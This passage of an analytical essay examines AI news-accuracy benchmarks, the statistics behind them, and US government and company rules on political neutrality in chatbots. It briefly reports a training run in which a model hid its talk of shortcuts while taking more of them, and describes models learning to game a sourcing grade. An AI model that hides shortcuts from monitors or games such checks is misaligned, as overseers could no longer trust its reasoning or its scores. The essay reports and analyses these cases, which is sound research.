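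One reason is that it covers only four models. The correlation between their source scores and the share of their answers without false claims is −0.31, and leaving out GPT-5.5 changes it to +0.26. With four data points, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.95 in either direction to be statistically significant. The models also differ in many other ways, such as their training and search engines, and any of these could affect accuracy more than the choice of sources does.

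The source score also doesn't measure whether a cited article supports the answer's claims, so an answer can misrepresent an excellent article without losing points. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a post about the results, gives an example. Claude credited two quotations about Democrats' use of social media to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. An answer with this mistake could link to the NPR story and still earn full marks for that source.

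The source and accuracy scores may not cover the same answers. NewsBench excludes answers without citations from the source score, but the accuracy figures apparently include them. If an assistant answers easy questions from memory and cites sources only for hard ones, the easy answers will raise its accuracy without affecting its source score.

Answers that make more claims are more likely to contain an error. If 3 percent of an assistant's claims are false and the errors are independent, 74 percent of its answers with 10 claims will have no errors, but only 54 percent of those with 20 claims. This probably explains why Grok had more answers with an error than Claude, although a smaller share of Grok's claims were false. It doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer than Gemini and still had far fewer answers with errors.

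NewsBench counts a claim as true unless evidence clearly contradicts it, which is its main limitation on contested topics. An answer can take one side of an unresolved dispute without lowering its accuracy score. The errors NewsBench counts are mostly things like wrong dates, numbers and names. This is a reasonable way to grade, much like calibrating a standard on settled questions, but it makes "91.1 percent accurate" a better description of the uncontroversial details in GPT-5.5's answers than of what they say about the dispute itself.

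### Checking the judge

An AI judge produced these accuracy figures, and it tended to reject claims that experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers therefore reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts true. In 60 percent of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible, including those that experts had agreed with from the start.

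Together, the two percentages imply that the experts originally disagreed with nearly four in ten of the judge's "false" verdicts. Some of those disagreements were the experts' own mistakes. But "defensible" is a generous standard, because under NewsBench's rule an ambiguous claim counts as true. A judge that follows the rule shouldn't flag such a claim, so fewer than 85 percent of the verdicts must have been correct under the rule.

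The choice of judge may also have helped GPT-5.5, which came out as the most accurate model, because the judge that checked the claims ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The judge could look for evidence online, but it might not check a false claim if it would make the same mistake itself. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between GPT-5.5, which had errors in 9 percent of its answers, and Claude, which had errors in 41 percent. Forum AI could measure the effect by repeating the test with a judge from another company.

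### "Strongest-looking citations"

Forum AI went further in its public statement about the results than the paper did. It said that the most professional-looking answers, with the "strongest-looking citations," were also "the most likely to contain buried factual errors," and called this one of the study's sharpest findings (quoted in *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Star). If the statement is true, premise 4 is worse than unproven, because readers should treat strong-looking citations as a warning.

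The published data don't support a claim that strong. Forum AI's post mentions only Claude, which had the highest source score and errors in more than four in ten answers. But Grok had the lowest source score and slightly more answers with errors, and Gemini came second on both measures. The published scores are also averages for whole models, while the statement is about individual answers. Averages can hide the opposite pattern, as in this invented example:

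| | Well-sourced answers | Poorly sourced answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 48 of 80 accurate (60%) | 10 of 20 accurate (50%) | 58 of 100 |
| Assistant B | 38 of 40 accurate (95%) | 54 of 60 accurate (90%) | 92 of 100 |
| Both together | 86 of 120 accurate (72%) | 64 of 80 accurate (80%) | 150 of 200 |

Whichever assistant people use, they have more reason to trust its well-sourced answers than its poorly sourced ones. But Assistant A has better sources than Assistant B and is much less accurate. When we combine their answers, the poorly sourced ones look more reliable because most of them come from Assistant B. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. People usually know which assistant they are using, so the first two rows are what matter to them.

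Forum AI has about 12,500 answers from the four models, and most presumably have both scores, so it could easily check whether each model's well-sourced answers are more accurate than its poorly sourced ones. Anthropic, whose model the post singled out, told Bloomberg it would welcome the chance to review the data.

Forum AI's most quoted figure is that 90 percent of the answers about elections were flawed. According to the post, this includes answers that contained a factual error, had a clear partisan lean or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. The Star reports that only about 36 percent of the election answers had a factual error. So about 54 percent of the election answers had no factual error that the judge could find and failed only for their slant or sources.

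That is a surprisingly large share. Across all topics, almost a quarter of answers failed the neutrality test and about 15 percent cited a state-controlled outlet, so at most about 40 percent failed at least one of those tests. Either the election answers did much worse than the rest, or the 90 percent figure used a broader test of sources than the post describes. Forum AI's statement to the press refers only to "source selection." That could include commercial sources, which more than 45 percent of all answers cited. The post reports which way the slanted election answers leaned but not how many were slanted, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

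Combining the tests also makes the figure useless for checking premise 4. An answer counts as a failure if it is accurate but cites Al Jazeera once, or if it gives the wrong date for an election. Researchers have to count these two kinds of failure separately to find out whether bad sources predict errors.

### Suitable sources, badly reported

A much larger study found a similar mismatch between choosing good sources and using them well. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, asked ten models 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and graded 761,495 of the citations in their answers. An AI judge sorted each source by type and subject, and a fixed table determined whether that type was suitable. A personal blog, for example, is acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. The judge also checked whether the answer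 reported the source faithfully.

None of the ten models did well at both choosing suitable sources and reporting them accurately. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source for 8 percent of its citations but misreported the source in 42 percent. Claude Haiku chose an unsuitable source for 30 percent of its citations and misreported the source in 12 percent.

Seo and colleagues describe the failures as independent, which would mean that a citation's suitability does not predict its faithfulness. But their published percentages imply a slight negative link, with answers misreporting about 33 percent of the suitable sources and 24 percent of the unsuitable ones. This may be another case of Simpson's paradox, since models like GPT-5 supplied many of the suitable sources and misreported a lot of them. The percentages therefore do not show that any given model reports blogs more faithfully than government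 websites.

A model that misreports a source may still be saying something true, because it can get a fact right from its training and cite the wrong page. The study's questions were also mostly practical, on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. But the study does suggest why source scores might not track accuracy. Models from the same company had similar profiles, and Seo and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the companies' search systems. A company could therefore raise its source score by improving its search system, even if its model still misread the pages.

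More searching doesn't necessarily help either. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) varied how many times a model could search or open pages while it wrote a research report. When they raised the limit from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that the source supported fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Throughout, more than 92 percent of the links worked and more than 92 percent led to a relevant page, so checking only those two things would not have revealed the decline.

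Part of the drop may come from how Onweller and colleagues matched claims to citations. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, their program applies it to every uncited sentence before it. A model that writes longer passages after more searching would look worse, even if its links were just as good. But the program treated both models the same way and GPT-5.4 fell much further, so the method probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

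### What happens when models get better evidence

Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70 percent of chatbots' errors about the day's news to retrieval, and better sources should help with these errors. The largest improvement on record comes from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models to rate political claims that PolitiFact had already rated on its six-point scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire." The main comparison used more than 6,000 claims. They scored the models with macro F1, which gives each rating equal weight and equals 1 for a perfect result.

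1. Standard models that relied on memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3.
2. Models designed to reason at length did just 0.06 better on average.
3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and hardly ever cited a page.
4. The researchers then gave the models summaries of the PolitiFact articles that best matched each claim. Scores rose by 233 percent on average, and the best reached 0.90.

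This is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it looks, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The six summaries supplied included the one for the right article 98 percent of the time, so a model could do very well by finding it and copying the verdict. PolitiFact's verdicts were also the answer key, so the experiment has the circularity that Lynch and Silva describe.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models lack access to the right information, not the ability to reason about it. That may be true, but models that can copy a verdict hardly need to reason. A better test would supply the evidence from each article without the verdict. The experiment does show that models will use a reliable page when they have one, which is useful to know because GPT-4o with ordinary web search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46 percent of its answers.

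A source rating can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones when almost every source passes. According to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, NewsGuard rated nearly 99 percent of the cited sources as generally credible, but the models with web search still got many verdicts wrong.

An experiment by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard comes closer to the comparison that premise 4 needs, because it looks at individual answers from the same chatbot. In July 2026 they asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports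 that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

This supports premise 4, though not strongly. NPR reports the pattern only for Claude and doesn't say how large the difference was. If Claude failed at the average rate, it had only seven or eight failed answers.

The bad sources may not have caused the failures, either. In a working paper that NPR also describes, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. An assistant may cite a propaganda site because nobody else has written about the subject, and it may get the answer wrong for the same reason. A reader can treat the propaganda site as a warning whether or not it caused the error. But a developer who blocks the site may not get a better answer, because there may be no good page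 to replace it.

An answer can cite a reliable financial page and still copy the wrong number from it. Factual sources can even make answers worse. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on events that were already over, with and without sources the models had found. The sources generally helped with widely covered events, such as movements in major stock indexes. They tended to hurt on questions that needed a precise figure, such as a politician's approval rating, probably because the pages contained several similar numbers and dates. Forum AI found mistakes of this kind in answers about finance, where assistants confused the return since January with the return over the past 12 months.

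More direct evidence may come from a project described in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The project asks chatbots the same questions every day and scores the answers separately for factuality, transparency and timeliness, among other things. Researchers could use these scores to see whether a chatbot's more transparent answers are also more accurate. The first report covers only 22 questions, which is too few to settle much, but Full Fact plans to publish more over the next year.

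### Training for the grade

Even if a process standard predicts accuracy today, it may stop doing so once companies train their models to meet it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable when people make it a target.

Suppose the company behind the assistant with 1,000 answers trains it to pass the process test, and the training makes the answers look better without making any more of them accurate. Now 98 percent of the accurate answers and 95 percent of the inaccurate ones pass. The company can advertise that the pass rate has risen from 81 to 97 percent. But only 686 of the 971 passing answers, or about 71 percent, are accurate, so a pass now adds almost nothing to the reader's initial 70 percent confidence.

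If the test rewards official sources, training will favor any habit that leads the assistant to cite more of them, whether or not anyone intends it. The assistant might learn to read government reports before it writes, which would probably improve its answers. Or it might write the same answer as before and replace a link to a blog with a link to a government page on the same subject. Both habits raise the score, and the second is easier to learn. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar result from a small training run at the company that discouraged a model from discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. Talk of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while signs that the model was taking them rose by 26 percent.

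Some standards are harder to satisfy superficially. An assistant can cite a government page instead of a blog without changing the text of its answer, but if graders also check citation support, the government page has to contain the claim. This check would catch many false claims about settled facts, since reliable pages seldom contain them. It works less well on contested topics, where an assistant can usually find a respectable page for either side.

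Graders can also detect the problem by continuing to check the accuracy of a sample of answers on settled questions, including answers that fail the process test. If the company's assistant had improved, a larger share of all its answers would be accurate. In the example, that share stays at 70 percent, although graders who tracked only the pass rate would report a big improvement. The accuracy of the failing answers rises from 37 to 48 percent because the test has become worse at separating accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

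## Process standards in government rules and company instructions

A company has even more reason to train its model to earn a good grade when a contract depends on that grade. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles," truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Much of the wording resembles the process standards that researchers use. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that Trump wants kept out of the models.

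### The two principles, clause by clause

The middle column is an assessment of each clause, not part of the order.

| Clause | Type of standard | What an official has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Models "shall be truthful" when users want facts or analysis | Conclusion | What the true answer is |
| They prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" | Mixed | Whether the history is right, and whether the method is scientific |
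| They "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" | Mostly process | Which information is reliable |
| They are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" | Unclear | What neutrality means |
| They don't "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" | Mixed | Which views are dogmas |
| "such as DEI" | Content | Nothing, because Trump has already decided |
| Developers don't "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" | Mostly process | What the developer intended, and which judgments are ideological |
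| Exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily see | Process | Whether users can see them |

The clause on uncertainty comes closest to a process standard for answers, but an official can't always apply it without taking a side. Suppose a federal employee asks whether vaccines cause autism, and the assistant says no. An official who accepts the CDC's new wording will think the evidence is incomplete and fault the assistant for sounding too sure, while most vaccine researchers would fault it if it hedged.

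The order's definition of DEI mixes process and content too. It covers the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex," which is a fault regardless of politics. It also covers the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An assistant could explain the research on systemic racism, attribute every finding and cite the critics, and an official could still object that it had incorporated the concept. DEI is the only ideology the order names as a dogma.

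Trump's order could have dealt with the three failures it describes without naming DEI. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, which is historically inaccurate. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, a difference anyone would notice by comparing the two requests. A third said that a user shouldn't misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, presenting a moral opinion as its own.

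The exception for visible judgments makes part of the second principle a disclosure rule. Vendors can show that they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. If a vendor discloses the whole prompt, nobody has to decide which parts are ideological, but any bias in the prompt remains.

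### Paperwork for every vendor

On December 11, 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which told agencies how to apply the order. He repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI." Those words remain in the order, which a memorandum can't amend.

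Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guides for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for more, including:

- how the system prompt tells the model to respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
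- features that make the model cite its sources or show the provenance of its answers

So sourcing transparency, probably the easiest process standard to check, is optional.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance relatively limited because it doesn't ban any particular model and mainly requires vendors to provide information. Hickok (2026) criticizes it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Both descriptions are fair. Vought doesn't require anyone outside the vendor to repeat its bias tests, and a model can do well on one such test and poorly on another.

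Under the memorandum, agencies must give their staff a way to report individual answers that violate the rules, and they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the system. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a reported answer was biased, and Vought doesn't explain how.

### What agencies did after the March deadline

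Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the principles in May, two months after the deadline. The housing department, HUD, issued an instruction that applies them to its own AI purchases. The General Services Administration (GSA) matters more, because it runs contracts that the whole government uses. It rewrote its AI clause twice in seven months:

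| Version | Names DEI? | What the contractor must do about bias |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Yes | Make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles |
| June 2026 draft | No | "Ensure" that the model follows them |
| Final clause, in force since October 19, 2026 | No | Use "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity |

The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, banned intentional partisan judgments without the order's exception for judgments that users can see. A company could therefore have followed the order by publishing an instruction and still broken the contract.

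The same draft had a stronger sourcing rule than anything in the memorandum. A system that searched the web or a database would have had to give "complete source attribution," with direct links and excerpts from the material it used. Federal buyers could then have seen much of what outside researchers can't, such as pages an assistant relied on but didn't cite.

GSA also reserved the right to test models with its own benchmarks and to keep those benchmarks secret. Secrecy stops companies from training for the test, but it also stops them from challenging a test that treats one side's opinion as the correct answer. The June draft made a sensible compromise. It required GSA to reveal its benchmarks if the agency cited biased AI as grounds for acting against a contractor, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins,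 2026).

Companies still objected to the June draft. A contractors' coalition said its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality," because many resell or operate models that others built, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Four civil liberties and technology groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles (EPIC, 2026).

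*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version of GSA's AI contract clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and nearly all mention of the principles. The clause keeps the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend its use at any time. GSA issued the clause as a change to its own purchasing rules, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow.

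The word "unsolicited" is close to a process standard. If a user asks about a tax form and the assistant volunteers an opinion on abortion, anyone can see that the user didn't ask for it. The word "ideological" is much harder to apply. Suppose a user asks for the history of a national park, and the answer mentions that the government forced a tribe off the land. Officials will disagree about whether this is basic history or ideology.

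Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people." Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that officials could still use the clause to pressure vendors for political reasons, but that it left them less room to do so than earlier drafts had.

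### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

Two weeks before Trump signed the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta a demand about a conclusion. He wrote because of how chatbots had responded to the request "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." His letters relied on a test of six chatbots by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group. Most ranked Trump last and one refused to answer, according to American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025).

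Bailey called this a "straightforward historical question" in *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, his office's announcement. As evidence that the answers were wrong, the announcement cites the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states, and Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem. But people also dispute whether support for Israel is the right measure of a president's record on antisemitism. Trump's critics would point instead to his 2022 dinner with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who denies the Holocaust. Nobody can rank the presidents without first deciding how much each of these counts.

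The announcement says that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Trump last. It doesn't say that Microsoft's Copilot did, although Microsoft received a letter too.

Bailey demanded that the companies explain whether they trained their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently, and that they hand over all internal records on how they select, curate or censor inputs. Both demands concern process, and some of the records resemble what federal buyers now request. But Bailey made them because of where the chatbots had ranked Trump. A company that wanted to avoid another letter would have had more reason to change the ranking than to improve its sources. If Bailey's complaint had been about process, he would have asked whether the chatbots explained their criteria and supported their claims about each president.

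Bailey threatened a consumer protection case on the grounds that the companies might have broken Missouri law by advertising biased answers as neutral facts. Two First Amendment scholars thought the companies had a strong legal defense, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their regulatory powers to coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago applied the same reasoning to Bailey's threat. Evelyn Douek of Stanford warned that companies might give in anyway because they have political reasons to appease officials.

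Bailey had earlier been on the other side of a similar argument in Missouri's lawsuit against the federal government for pressing social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. The Supreme Court ruled that the state and its fellow plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.

The letters seem to have had little public effect. Bailey left office in September 2025 for a senior job at the FBI. The office of Bailey's successor, Catherine Hanaway, lists the announcement among its old press releases but reports no outcome, and there appears to have been no lawsuit over the rankings. The companies may have changed their chatbots quietly, but there is no public record of it.

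### What the companies tell their own models

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have also published instructions for how their models should handle contested topics. All three sets of instructions are worded as process standards, but each company either leaves at least one judgment about content to the model or makes it in advance.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section called "Assume an objective point of view." Since February 2025, OpenAI has used this section to ask models to describe "significant views, particularly those supported by reliable sources." This is a version of due weight, so it is mainly a process standard, but it requires the same judgments about which views are significant and which sources are reliable. OpenAI openly judges content on basic human rights, where it wants models to say that violations are wrong instead of staying neutral.

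Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also contains process standards, such as giving balanced information on political questions and using "neutral terminology" in place of politically loaded words. Choosing a neutral word can be difficult when each side has its own term, as with "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented immigrant." Claude also has to judge where a consensus exists. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example to get one-sided arguments for debate practice.

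In its published instructions for Grok in July 2025, xAI told the model to look for sources representing all parties and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased." The second rule is worded neutrally, but it decides in advance how far to trust journalists, a question that divides Americans. It also doesn't apply the same suspicion to posts on X, which Grok searches too. xAI added that Grok needn't mention the assumption to users, so people who read only its answers wouldn't know about it.

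That month, xAI also instructed Grok not to avoid claims that are "politically incorrect, as long as they are well substantiated." Requiring evidence is a process standard, but encouraging politically incorrect claims favors a type of content. xAI deleted the instruction after Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler," though the company later blamed other instructions for the episode.

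A rule about sources can in effect be a rule about conclusions. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. It excluded sources based on their conclusions, so Grok would have had to ignore both a careful investigation and a baseless rumor if they said Musk spread misinformation.

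This is a good argument for disclosure, because users could object to the instruction once they found it. But published instructions don't reveal everything that shapes an answer. Two companies could give their models the same instructions and get different answers because they trained the models on different data or rewarded different behavior.

### The government as buyer and as judge

Hall argues that government should set ground rules but not judge particular answers, partly because of the First Amendment. In the Forum AI essay, he warns that official rulings on AI content would lead to the state-directed control of information that the amendment exists to prevent. He also points out that the government has its own political interests. This is the stronger point on many contested topics, because the government is often a party to the dispute, as it was over tariffs and the Iran war.

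The best counterargument is that a buyer may set terms for what it buys. Trump's order treats buying differently from regulating, saying that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but must not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. No company has a right to sell the government a chatbot. An agency that wants an assistant to draft speeches defending its policies can reasonably ask for one-sided drafts, just as it can ask its human speechwriters.

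The government can sometimes set terms on content as a buyer, but it shouldn't describe them as neutral standards. It has less freedom to set terms that affect what the seller says to other customers. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but couldn't use it to control what the groups said outside the program.

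That distinction is awkward for AI because companies often sell the same underlying model to everyone. If an agency asks for a special system prompt, only its own staff will get the resulting answers. If it demands changes to the training data, the company may find it cheaper to change the model for the public too. Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) makes a similar point about the whole industry, given how much the government buys. The June draft of GSA's clause covered the selection of training data, which is much harder to defend than terms about how an agency's own copy is set up.

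Companies also have to consider what else a powerful customer might do. In early 2026 the Trump administration cut Anthropic out of federal contracts during a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department's AI "will not be woke." The federal appeals court in Washington later backed the department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that other contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. A company that has watched the case may be slow to challenge an official who calls an answer ideological, even though the case wasn't about how Claude answers political questions.

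Disclosure rules reduce this danger but don't remove it, because officials can use disclosed documents to embarrass a company, as Douek feared Bailey would. Such rules are still safer than letting officials grade conclusions. If the State Department graded an assistant's answer on whether Iran had posed an imminent threat, it would be judging a claim made by its own secretary, Marco Rubio. It could avoid this by checking only how the assistant attributed and sourced the claim.
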